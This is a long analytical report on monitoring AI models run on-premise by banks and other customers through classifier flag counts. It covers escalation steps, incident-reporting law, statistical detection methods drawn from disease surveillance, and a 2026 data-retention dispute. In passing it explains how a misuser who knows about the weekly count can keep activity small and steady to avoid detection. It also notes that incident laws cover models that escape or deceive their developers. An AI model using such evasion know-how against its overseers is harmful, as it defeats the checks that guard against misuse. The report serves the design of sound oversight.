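A profile relies on the customer's description of its own work, so a front company could invent a respectable testing team. The approved workspace is also the most valuable one for a thief to enter, because attacks there look normal. Anthropic therefore requires security measures such as phishing-resistant logins and replacing API keys at least every seven days. It also normally requires data retention from everyone in the program, though some customers are exempt. The provider treats approved work differently but continues to monitor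 it.

In a true on-premise deployment, the profile would be part of the classifier's settings on the bank's machines. The provider would have to include those settings in the attestation. Otherwise, an administrator could extend the testers' profile to the whole bank.

### What a provider can do with an unverified flag

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible responses "if we learn that a user has violated our policies". An unverified flag doesn't establish a violation. With 500 false flags for every 9 correct ones, suspending an account after each flag would make sense only if stopping one harmful request justified about 56 wrongful suspensions. It clearly doesn't when the request is about spam, but it might when the request could help someone make a biological weapon, especially if the suspension lasted only an hour.

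A provider can therefore match its response to the possible harm and to how easily it could undo a mistake. A fair sequence might be:

1. *Ask the customer about the flag.* This is reasonable after any alert. The question should include the category, time and account, so that the customer can find the request, and a deadline for the answer.
2. *Contact someone more senior.* If the deadline passes, the provider can write to a person outside the team that sent the request, such as the head of internal audit.
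3. *Restrict one account.* After several severe flags that don't look like the same error repeated, the provider could limit the number of requests or block more of them in the flagged category.
4. *Suspend one account temporarily.* This suits signs of a stolen login, where the customer would probably want the same thing, and the most dangerous categories. A person should be available to hear an appeal within hours.
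5. *Suspend the whole customer.* A high number of flags shouldn't be enough for this. Better reasons include refusing to review any flags, blocking reports or giving answers that an audit has disproved.
6. *End the contract.* This should require confirmed misuse or a lasting refusal to cooperate.

In an on-premise deployment, the provider would have to ask the bank to suspend an account, unless the provider had built a way to suspend accounts remotely into the software. It could also refuse to renew the model's decryption key, but that would cut off everyone at the bank. The first two steps therefore matter more in an on-premise deployment than in the cloud.

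OpenAI uses a similar sequence for individual ChatGPT users. Kumari reports that when OpenAI flags an attempt to obtain or generate sexual material involving children, it shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Further violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police. A 24-hour pause is a modest penalty for one wrongly flagged person, but the same pause on an API key used for a bank's fraud checks could affect thousands of people who never used the model.

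OpenAI considers past or repeat violations when it decides on a penalty. If a provider counted unreviewed flags as violations, the vaccine laboratory would build up a long record from one recurring error. The provider should count only the flags that someone has confirmed, and delete the rest from the account's record after a fixed period.

Mistakes can affect many people. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page. The page gives no error rate, but if 1% of those bans had been wrong, 14,500 accounts would have lost access by mistake. Most providers can recheck a ban by reading the conversation. A provider that receives only flags would have to use one of the methods above, so it has more reason to avoid permanent penalties at the start.

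### Legal duties that need content or facts

#### Child sexual abuse material

US law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. A category and a severity aren't enough to decide whether an image shows abuse, so OpenAI has people review the images it exempts from zero data retention.

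If the bank ran the model on-premise, the image would never reach the provider. The bank should report the image directly to NCMEC or the police and get legal advice on how to preserve the evidence. It shouldn't send the image to the provider to check the flag, because passing on such an image can itself be a crime. The bank's legal duty to report may differ from a cloud provider's, so its lawyers would have to determine what that duty is before the first alert.

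OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new image classifier in November 2026. OpenAI offers the classifier to vetted organisations through an API, so a customer that isn't allowed to send images outside its own systems couldn't use it to check them.

#### Safety incidents

Other laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. They generally call for facts about what happened, not for transcripts.

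California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. As Anthropic explains, one of its main requirements is that developers of the most capable models publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's own framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, along with its response to safety incidents. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

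New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting limit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Few flags would lead to such a report, even among the correct ones. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and certain cases in which a model escapes or deceives its developer. A failed attempt to break into twelve servers wouldn't qualify and a break-in that shut down a hospital might, but the alert would read "cyberattack, high" in both cases. For a California report, the developer has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and describe it briefly. The developer would need the customer's help with everything except perhaps the date.

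A seven-day review is also too slow for the reporting deadlines. An unverified flag with a 1.8% chance of being correct probably doesn't count as discovering an incident, so the legal deadline wouldn't start with the alert. But if the bank confirmed an attack on the second day and replied on the seventh, regulators would hear about it five days later than necessary. With an on-premise model, the provider might have no other way to learn of the attack. The contract should therefore require the bank to report a confirmed incident within a day, including the date, the harm so far and whether the attack is ongoing.

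## What flag rates show over time and across many deployments

A provider that can't read the bank's 509 flags may still be able to use the flag rate to estimate how many requests are harmful. Health agencies use the same arithmetic to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes.

### From a flag rate to an estimate of misuse

The flag rate is a mixture of correct and false flags. If the provider knows the classifier's two accuracy rates, it can solve for the share of requests that are harmful:

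harmful share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' work, which is close to what a safety classifier does. The top of the fraction removes the flags that harmless requests would produce. The bottom scales up the rest to account for harmful requests that the classifier missed.

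In the bank's quiet month, the flag rate was 0.0509%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.05% leaves 0.0009%, and dividing by 0.8995 gives 0.001%, or 10 harmful requests in a million. That is exactly right, but only because the example uses the exact false positive rate. Suppose the provider believes the rate is 0.05% and is slightly wrong:

| Actual false positive rate | Flags in the month | Estimated harmful requests | True number |
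|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 409 | −101 | 10 |
| 0.05% | 509 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.051% | 519 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.06% | 609 | 121 | 10 |

If the real rate is 0.06%, the estimate is about twelve times that. Even an error of one part in fifty doubles it. The true positive rate matters much less here. If the classifier caught 45% of harmful requests instead of 90%, the estimate would be 5 instead of 10.

Chance also adds error, even when both rates are exactly right. A monthly count that averages 509 has a standard deviation of about 23, roughly the square root of the average, so the estimate varies by about 25. In an ordinary month, the estimate could be anywhere from below zero to nearly 60.

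Negative estimates are a familiar problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to the rate at which language models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the false positive rate was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected results were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. Doing so is sensible for a single result but would mislead a provider with many customers. If a hundred banks each had 10 harmful requests and the provider changed the negative estimates to zero before averaging, it would get about 16 per bank instead of 10. The provider should add up the raw counts first and then correct the total.

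#### Measuring the false positive rate

The obvious way to measure the false positive rate is to run the classifier on requests that people have confirmed to be harmless. To get the measurement error down to 9 flags per million, the size of the signal in the quiet month, the provider would need about six million such requests, which is half a year of the bank's traffic.

The provider might instead use an error rate measured on its cloud traffic. *AI reviewers* assumes that its classifier's error rates are the same across all the items it corrects, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also requires error rates to be the same if those measured on one model are to be reused for another. There is little reason to expect a classifier to have the same error rates on a bank's traffic as on the general public's.

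The rates also have to refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined an automatic judge of AI agents that handle transactions, warns that its detection rate was measured for whole patterns of failure, but the correction needed a rate for single conversation turns. EFS has a similar problem because one Safety Case can list several transcripts. The number of cases divided by the number of requests therefore can't be corrected with an accuracy rate measured on single requests.

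The same work shows that low counts can be misleading. Its judge caught about one defect in five, so a reported defect rate of 10% implied a true rate of roughly 29% to 56%. When the judge reported no defects, no correction could recover the true number. Given three harmful requests, a biology classifier that caught one in five would miss all three about half the time, and the bank would report zero.

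#### Counting confirmed flags

The bank's reviewers go through the 509 flags anyway, so the bank can report how many they confirm, which is a much better number than the flag rate. If they confirm nine, that count excludes the false positives, and the provider only has to divide it by the true positive rate to estimate the number of real cases (9 / 0.9 = 10).

A confirmed count is also far less noisy. If harmful use doubles, the confirmed count rises from about 9 to 18. Without any change in harmful use, it would reach 18 or more in only about one month in 190. The raw count rises from 509 to 518, too small a change to notice. Anthropic could keep a confirmed count for each EFS customer from the findings that security teams send back.

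The reviewers have to be honest and accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 2% of the false flags, they would add ten false confirmations to the nine correct ones. If the bank's managers were behind the misuse, they could report any confirmed count they wanted, while the raw count would be harder to fake convincingly.

### What pooling adds

Adding up the counts from many deployments reduces the effect of chance. Take a hundred banks like this one, each with 509 flags in a normal month:

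| | One deployment | A hundred deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Normal count | 509 | 50,900 |
| Random variation (one standard deviation) | about 23 | about 226 |
| Extra flags if harmful use doubles | 9 | 900 |
| Extra flags divided by random variation | 0.4 | 4 |

The provider would very probably notice a change four times as large as the usual random variation if it knew the normal count from a long history. About 57 deployments would be enough for a change three times as large as that variation. A single bank would need 57 months to gather the same evidence, and its staff, work and classifier would change in that time.

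But pooling doesn't remove errors that all the deployments share. If the false positive rate at every bank drifted from 0.05% to 0.0509%, a relative change of 1.8%, the total would also rise by 900. The provider would have strong evidence that something had changed but couldn't tell whether it was the attackers or the classifier. Adding more deployments wouldn't help, because the extra flags from both causes would grow at the same rate.

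The figure of 226 also assumes that false flags occur independently. If false flags came in bursts of twenty because agents resent the same text, random variation across the hundred deployments would be about 1,000. That would again hide a doubling of harmful use, unless customers grouped near-identical requests before counting. Any noise that customers add to their counts for privacy makes the change even harder to detect.

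### A baseline for each deployment

To decide whether a count is unusual, the provider needs a *baseline*, the count it would expect if nothing had happened. One baseline for all customers won't work. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System*, a study of Peruvian navy ships and bases, lists average weekly rates from 1.84 cases per 1,000 people at one clinic to 55.04 on one ship. A single limit of 10 per 1,000 would trigger an alarm on the ship in a typical week, but not at the clinic even if cases rose to five times their normal number.

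AI customers probably differ at least as much. Fourteen biology flags in a month would be very unusual at a law firm that normally has none. At a drug company that normally has 40, 14 more would be about two standard deviations above normal, which is worth checking but could be chance.

The Peruvian system is an example of *syndromic surveillance*, in which health agencies count symptoms, medicine sales or calls to telephone health lines without waiting for a laboratory diagnosis. Like the provider, these agencies have counts but not the facts behind each case, so their methods for building baselines are a good place to start.

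Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, tested several outbreak-detection algorithms. The simplest compares today's count with a baseline from the previous seven days. A variant leaves the two most recent days out of the baseline, so that an outbreak that has just begun doesn't raise it. The most elaborate, which detected the most outbreaks, is a regression on three years of data that allows for the day of the week, the month, holidays and a long-term trend.

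The long-term trend matters especially for AI because companies tend to use more of it each year. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, found that an English method without a trend term raised far more false alarms on some series with an underlying upward trend. Dividing flags by requests only partly corrects for growth in use. When staff switch from a chatbot to agents, one task may involve twenty requests instead of one, so the flag rate per request can fall while the harm per task stays the same.

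A short baseline adapts quickly when the bank's work changes, but it also adjusts to a thief who increases his activity slowly. A long baseline makes him easier to detect but takes months to adjust to a new department. Neither helps if the thief was there from the start, because his activity is already part of the baseline. The real hospital data that Jackson and colleagues used as a baseline must likewise already have contained outbreaks, so they avoided calling their alerts on ordinary days "false positives". One of the English methods gives less weight to unusually high past weeks, which keeps a known incident from inflating the baseline for years.

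### Control charts and CUSUM

Once the provider has a baseline, it can draw a *control chart*, a graph of the counts with a limit above which someone investigates. The bank averages about 117 flags a week, with a standard deviation of about 11. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 150. If nothing has changed, the weekly count would exceed that limit by chance less than once in ten years.

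The chart is good at catching sudden jumps, but it treats each week separately. If a thief adds 15 flags every week, the average rises to 132, and most weeks stay well below 150. *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small excesses that a control chart ignores:

1. Choose an allowance of about half the increase worth detecting. For an increase of 11 or 12 flags a week, the allowance is 6.
2. Each week, subtract the baseline and the allowance from the count. Here that means subtracting 123.
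3. Add the result to last week's running total. If the new total is negative, set it to zero, so that quiet weeks don't build up credit against later busy ones.
4. Investigate when the total passes a limit, commonly about five standard deviations, or 55 flags.
5. After the investigation, set the total back to zero.

Suppose the thief starts in week 2:

| Week | Flags | Flags minus 123 | Running total |
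|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | −11 | 0 |
| 2 | 131 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 125 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 140 | 17 | 27 |
| 5 | 128 | 5 | 32 |
| 6 | 137 | 14 | 46 |
| 7 | 133 | 10 | 56 |

The running total passes 55 in week 7, although no single week came near 150. With false alarms similarly rare in both methods, CUSUM takes about 10 weeks on average to detect a lasting increase of one standard deviation, while the control chart takes about 44. For an increase of two standard deviations, CUSUM takes about 4 weeks on average and the control chart about 6.

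These delays are long for a break-in, so CUSUM is no substitute for acting on severe alerts. It also can't detect the doubling of harmful use in the quiet month, because the doubling adds only about two flags a week and the allowance of 6 cancels them out. With a smaller allowance, the extra flags would accumulate, but so slowly that ordinary changes at the bank would trigger the alarm first.

CUSUM's advantage may also be smaller in real data than in the textbook calculation. In *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, CUSUM was the fastest of six detection methods. Its average time to detection was about 22% shorter than the slowest method's, but only about 2% shorter than the second fastest's.

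False alarms also add up across charts. A provider with a hundred customers and eight categories would have 800 charts. If each raised a false alarm once every 700 weeks, the provider would get more than one a week and would have to ask a customer about each.

### Local incident or common cause

A pooled total of nine hundred extra flags across a hundred banks could come from a single bank or from nine extra flags at each bank, and the two cases call for very different responses.

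The provider can tell whether 900 extra flags came from one bank or were spread across a hundred by dividing each bank's excess by its own standard deviation. If they all came from one bank, that bank would be about 40 standard deviations above normal and the others would be at their usual levels. The provider would then ask that bank whether it had a stolen login, an agent stuck in a loop or a new team. If each bank had nine more flags, each would be only 0.4 standard deviations above normal, too little to stand out. The average across the hundred banks would still be clearly too high, which suggests a shared cause, such as a classifier update or a jailbreak that is spreading.

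This comparison needs a count for each customer. Secure aggregation, which gives the provider only the total, would hide the difference.

The provider can also make the comparison more informative by sending a new classifier to fifty of the hundred banks, chosen at random, and to the rest a month later. If flags rise only at the first fifty, the update is the likely cause, because a jailbreak would normally affect both groups. One month is enough to notice a difference of 20 flags per bank between the groups, but a difference of 9 is only about twice the random variation, so the provider would want a second month or more banks.

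If flags rise among both on-premise customers and cloud customers whose content the provider stores, the provider can read some of the flagged cloud requests to find out why. This is probably the fastest way to explain a shared rise, though it depends on the two groups doing similar work and using comparable classifiers.

### Other reasons for a rise

A rise from 1,090 flags to 2,000 could mean that attacks have increased. It could also have a much duller explanation:

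| Cause | What it looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier version or threshold | A jump on the day of the update, at every updated site | Score the same traffic with both versions |
| New main model | A jump on the day the model changes, mostly in flags on outputs | Send fixed prompts to both models and score the answers |
| New users | More requests and more accounts | Count new accounts separately |
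| Changed work | A rise in one category at one site | Ask the customer |
| Better reporting | More scored requests or more reporting sites | Compare the requests scored with the requests served |
| More misuse | Often a few accounts, but it can look like any of the above | Review the content |

It is easy to underestimate how much a change in a customer's work can affect its flag count. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of requests from a bank's security team and 0.05% of everyone else's. If the team grows and sends 30,000 requests a month instead of 10,000, while the bank's total number of requests stays the same, the bank gets 90 more false flags. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then add 100 to the estimated number of harmful requests. Separate counts for the security team and the rest of the bank would prevent this error, but would reveal more about the bank.

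Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues (2026), in *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries*, reviewed ten studies and found that promotions and stockpiling can raise medicine sales even when illness has not increased. Calls to health lines can also rise without more illness if people change when they seek help. Similarly, a phishing training course at a bank could raise the number of fraud flags without any increase in fraud.

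In an extreme case, Yemen's disease warning system generated 2,075 alerts in 2013 and 126,555 in 2017, about 61 times as many, according to *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance*. It detected six outbreaks in the first year and five in the last. Staff judged 95% of the 2017 alerts to be true, so errors alone don't explain the increase. Wider reporting and more disease may both have contributed, but the yearly totals don't show how much each did. A provider that had only the alert totals might have concluded that the danger had grown just as much.

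### Keeping a series comparable

Flag rates from before and after a classifier change aren't directly comparable, because the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. The usual remedy is an *overlap*, a period in which both versions score the same requests. The trial run that lets a bank check an update for hidden targets would provide this overlap with no extra work.

Suppose that in the month when both versions of the classifier run, the old one flags 509 requests and the new one flags 660, with 430 flagged by both. The new version raises 1.30 times as many flags, so the provider can divide later counts by 1.30 to compare them with earlier ones. It should do this separately for each category, since an update may double the fraud flags without changing the others.

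The 1.30 ratio is uncertain by about 3%, because a different month's traffic would have given a slightly different ratio. That uncertainty is larger than the 1.8% rise in the count when harmful use doubles. With a hundred deployments, it would shrink to about 0.3%. The ratio also goes out of date as the work changes. For example, if the new version is better at recognising harmless network scans, the ratio depends on how many scans the bank ran that month.

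*Fixed reference inputs* are a second safeguard. The provider supplies a set of, say, 2,000 harmless and harmful test requests, and the classifier scores them every week. An unchanged classifier should give them the same scores each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the scores or verdicts change, somebody has altered the weights, the threshold or the written policy. If they stay the same while the flag rate rises, either the traffic has changed or reports from earlier months are missing.

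The set should include many requests that score close to the threshold, because their verdicts are the first to change. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75, for example, changes the verdict on a request that scores 0.78 but not on one that scores 0.99. The developer also has to keep the reference set out of the training data. Otherwise a new version could do well on those 2,000 requests without doing any better on the bank's actual traffic.

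Reference inputs can't reveal a change in how the classifier performs on real work. If the penetration testers start using a tool whose output is new to the classifier, the false positive rate will rise while all 2,000 scores stay the same. The provider could add examples from the new tool, but it should report them as a second series and leave the original set unchanged.

With EFS, the stored traffic should allow an overlap of up to a month without the customer installing anything. But the product is too new for a useful series of flag rates.

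### Evidence from public health

There is no long series of flag rates from on-premise AI deployments on which to test these methods, but health agencies have used similar methods for decades, with rather discouraging results.

Jackson and colleagues added 310 simulated outbreaks of different sizes, lengths and shapes to real daily counts from hospitals around Seattle. They repeated each outbreak with many starting dates and set every method to raise one alert per 100 days when no outbreak had been added. Noufaily and colleagues simulated both the everyday counts and the outbreaks, using patterns typical of the English surveillance system. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* tested the Solomon Islands' surveillance system on outbreaks of four sizes.

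In *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System*, Straetemans, Altmann and colleagues (2008) compared two years of automatic signals in Germany with real outbreaks of *Campylobacter* (a bacterium that causes food poisoning) and norovirus that local health departments reported.

| Study | Outbreaks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | 34% to 54%, depending on the method | Alert rate fixed at one per 100 days |
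| Noufaily and colleagues | Most large ones, considerably fewer of the smallest | On 1.9% to 18.8% of days without an added short outbreak |
| *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* | 11.8% of small ones, 40.5% of very large ones | False alert rate of 10.8% |
| Straetemans and colleagues, *Campylobacter* | 44.1% | 93.6% of signals matched no reported outbreak |
| Straetemans and colleagues, norovirus | 58.9% | 24.5% of signals matched no reported outbreak |

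Even the best method in the Seattle study missed nearly half of the outbreaks. It detected 85% of them when the normal count averaged 2 cases a day, but only 28% when it averaged 60. When influenza-like cases doubled from 35 to 70 on a single day, it raised an alert 84% of the time, compared with 46% when there were 20 extra cases instead of 35.

Some of the detections were also due to chance. A method that raised alerts at random, averaging one per 100 days, would "detect" about 28% of outbreaks lasting 32 days. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which makes the results for long outbreaks look better than they are.

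For the bank, flag counts should work best in a rare category such as biological weapons, because the normal count is low. Misuse in that category could also do the most damage. Cyberattack flags at a bank with a busy testing team are closer to the 60-a-day case, and a more accurate classifier would help lower their normal count.

Faster detection tends to bring more false alarms. In the English comparison, the method with the fewest false alarms raised them on 1.9% of days, or about seven days a year for each series. Another method typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier but raised false alarms on 4.7% of days, or about seventeen a year. England's health agency was analysing more than 12,000 series a day, so even a 1.9% rate would mean over 200 false alarms daily. The agency assesses the risk behind each statistical alarm and acts on only a small share. A provider that receives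 only flags can't look further into the data behind an alarm, as the agency can.

The German results show how much the same kind of algorithm depends on what it counts. Norovirus cases usually belong to an outbreak, so a rise in them is meaningful. Most *Campylobacter* cases are isolated, and a rise is usually just more isolated cases. Flags from the bank's classifier resemble *Campylobacter* much more than norovirus, since over 98% of them in the quiet month had nothing to do with an attack. (The local reports that Straetemans and colleagues used for comparison were probably incomplete, so some of the unmatched signals may have been real outbreaks.)

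Local health departments generally found local outbreaks earlier and in more detail than the algorithm. Straetemans and colleagues concluded that automatic counts might be more useful for outbreaks spread over several counties, which no single department can easily recognise. *Effectiveness of the Facility for Elderly Surveillance System (FESSy)*, a Japanese study of homes for the elderly, also found that staff could detect outbreaks earlier than the system's algorithm. This supports a similar division of work in AI monitoring. The bank's security team is better placed to find a thief at the bank because it can read the transcripts, while the provider can more easily notice that thirty banks have the same problem.

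The comparison with disease makes AI monitoring look more effective than it is in one way, because a virus can't plan around surveillance. A thief who knows about the weekly count can keep his activity small and steady, and the Seattle methods were worst at finding outbreaks of that kind.

### Misuse that has no category

All of these methods count flags in predefined categories. If a new kind of misuse fits none of them, the classifier doesn't flag it and flag rates don't change. For example, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using Claude's answers on a huge scale to improve its own models. Those exchanges would not have matched any category in a classifier that covers only cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. The number of requests might have looked odd, but a large customer can have many good reasons for sending so many.

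Providers that hold the content can search for misuse without starting from a list of harms. Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations into broad topics so that staff can study how people use Claude. If several thousand conversations requested worked answers in the same unusual format, Clio could group them together, and an analyst could investigate their purpose.

In a second Anthropic method, *hierarchical summarization*, a model summarizes each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs that an account is doing something harmful. Anthropic uses it to monitor cyber misuse and Claude's ability to operate a computer. It can expose activity such as automated influence campaigns, which may break the rules only when their interactions are taken together.

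The bank could run tools like these on its own logs, but it would be hard to decide what to tell the provider. A topic label such as "questions about financing the purchase of a named competitor" reveals a secret even without quoting a prompt, and a label vague enough to protect the secret may be too vague to help the provider. The bank's own analysts could read the labels and pass on only the ones that look like misuse, but then the provider would again depend on the bank's judgement, and it wouldn't have even an unexplained flag to ask about.

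The provider may find it more practical to discover new kinds of misuse in cloud traffic that it is allowed to analyse, define a category for each, and send the updated classifier to on-premise customers. This would miss any kind of misuse that occurs only on-premise.

Counts also can't be rescored when the provider adds a category. The bank can run the new classifier over whatever traffic it still stores, which might be the last 30 days, but only the old totals remain for earlier months. Nobody can work out from "1,090 flags in March" how many requests the new category would have caught, so there is little history to build a baseline from.

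The bank could preserve a bit more information by reporting how many requests fell into each band of scores, such as 0.70 to 0.75, along with the number above the threshold. If the provider later decided that 0.75 would have been a better threshold than 0.80, it could recalculate the figures for earlier months exactly. But the counts would still depend on the old classifier and its categories, so applying a new classifier or category to March's requests would be possible only if someone had kept them.

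## Why customers accept or refuse this monitoring

A provider gets no flags from a customer that refuses to be monitored. In 2026, several organisations publicly faced the choice of whether to accept monitoring when Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition for using its strongest models. Anthropic offered different terms less than three months later. The dispute was about cloud-served models, but most of the objections would also come up at a bank that runs a model in its own data centre.

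### The retention dispute of 2026

By early April, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began keeping all the models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered them.

The rule affected organisations with zero data retention. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate security teams, the rule overrode agreements that customers had already negotiated and allowed no opt-out. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying with other Claude models.

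Anthropic's main reason for storing data was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Help Net Security points out that this explains why Anthropic would keep the data for some time, but not why it chose 30 days.

Microsoft was the most prominent company to hold back. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported on 11 June that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reported a concern that Anthropic's safety systems might flag customer data or company secrets, which a rival could then see during an investigation. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* noted that Microsoft still offered the model to its business customers,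 so it was apparently worried about its own data and did not think every business should reject the rule.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider it tests, because its test questions are useful only while they stay private. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. In July, however, the foundation published verified scores for another Anthropic model, Opus 5, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The 30-day rule does not apply to Opus 5 because it is not a Covered Model. This fits the foundation's explanation that it objected to the retention and not to Anthropic.

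The number of others that refused is harder to determine. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) says that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and other privacy rules. That claim is probably too strong, because the GDPR lets a supplier store personal data if there is a legal basis, a suitable contract and a limit on how long the data is kept. Many firms' promises to clients may be stricter than the law.

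Anthropic predicted in its August risk report that its data retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

On 19 August, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, presented Private Safety Processing as the way to keep offering zero data retention. It wrote that some recent deployments had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was also working on a softer rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), along with temporary zero data retention for eligible customers.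 It opened the EFS public beta on 23 November.

Pressure from OpenAI is at most part of the reason Anthropic changed course, although the order of events suggests it was the cause. Help Net Security reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months on the design with Anthropic, so the work must have begun before OpenAI's preview. Competition may have affected the timing, or the decision to offer temporary zero data retention. Anthropic also had investors to consider, since it had gone public only days before the beta, as Metz notes.

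#### What remained of the rule

Anthropic never dropped the 30-day requirement, which it still listed as the default for Covered Models in late November. Anthropic could withdraw the temporary zero data retention at any time. Customers have to apply for EFS, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access. A small clinic might have the same confidentiality duties as a large hospital group but less chance of being accepted.

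OpenAI's offer also has limits. Its November terms let OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. There are two versions of this:

- Under *Private Retention*, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires one.
- Under *Safety Retention*, which OpenAI may use if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

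The two companies' retention policies are therefore closer than they appeared in August. Anthropic requires retention by default and makes exceptions, while OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention by default and can withdraw it. A bank that chose OpenAI to keep outsiders from reading its prompts would want its contract to limit when Safety Retention could apply.

### Which objections flag-only reporting meets

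Customers objected to several different things, and flag-only reporting helps with some much more than others:

| Objection | Model in a cloud, content stored by the customer | Model and content on-premise |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's staff may read the data | Met | Met |
| The data sits with the provider | Met for stored content, but live requests pass through the cloud | Met |
| The provider holds the keys | Met on paper, but its software can still decrypt | Met, though the provider's classifier still reads the content |
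| The provider becomes another data vendor | Mostly met if the customer already uses that cloud | Mostly met, unless alerts count as client data |
| The provider decides what counts as misuse | Not met | Not met |
| A court could demand the records | Partly met | Partly met |

The first objection seems to have mattered most. According to Anthropic, businesses have long monitored their staff and want help monitoring AI agents. Help Net Security concludes that customers objected to who would do the review, never to review itself. With EFS, the customer's own staff do the review, which would also address Microsoft's worry about a rival reading its secrets. EFS does not satisfy a customer that objects to the provider's software reading the content, because a classifier has to read the content to work.

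#### Location and other companies

Willing distinguishes retention from *data sovereignty*, which concerns where data is and whose laws apply to it. If a German bank stores its EFS records in Frankfurt on storage owned by an American cloud company, US authorities may still be able to obtain them, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that such companies control, wherever they keep it. Willing advises buyers to ask about metadata and safety signals as well as prompts. This also applies to flag-only reporting, since the alerts may go to another country even if the content never does.

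EFS makes it easier for the bank to avoid adding a data vendor, since it can store the records with a cloud company it already uses. But the bank's other suppliers may use Claude too. Forrester warns that any software company could switch to one of the new models overnight, before its customers had assessed the change. If the bank's contract-management software switched, the bank's confidential documents could fall under the standard 30-day rule. Anthropic lets some products built on Claude offer zero data retention to their own eligible customers, so the bank would have to check each supplier separately.

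#### The provider's definition of misuse

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both companies for not disclosing their specific criteria for calling something a "cyberattack" or "unsafe". Anthropic's list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers cover partly addresses this, but a bank can't learn from it which pattern across 30 days of ordinary-looking requests would lead to an alert.

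Forrester objects more broadly that Anthropic decides how strict Fable 5's safeguards are for security and research teams worldwide, without any real public governance. At first, Fable 5 sent some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and would sometimes affect harmless requests. Even so, those sessions could include most of a day's work for the bank's penetration tester.

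If the definition of what the classifier should flag is wrong, flag-only reporting makes the mistake less harmful, because the bank's own staff see the flagged text and can explain it. But the provider still chooses the definition and could later change it, which was a central worry about Apple's abandoned plan to scan photos. The bank can protect itself only through its contract and by testing updates.

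#### Court orders

In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. According to an article covering the order, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained whether a court could obtain logs held on a customer's servers.

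US courts can order a party to hand over documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A provider could argue that records in the bank's storage, under the bank's key, are outside its control. The other side could reply that the provider's software opens those records regularly. A true on-premise deployment would give the provider a better argument, particularly if the provider had no remote access, but a court could still demand the alerts it had received.

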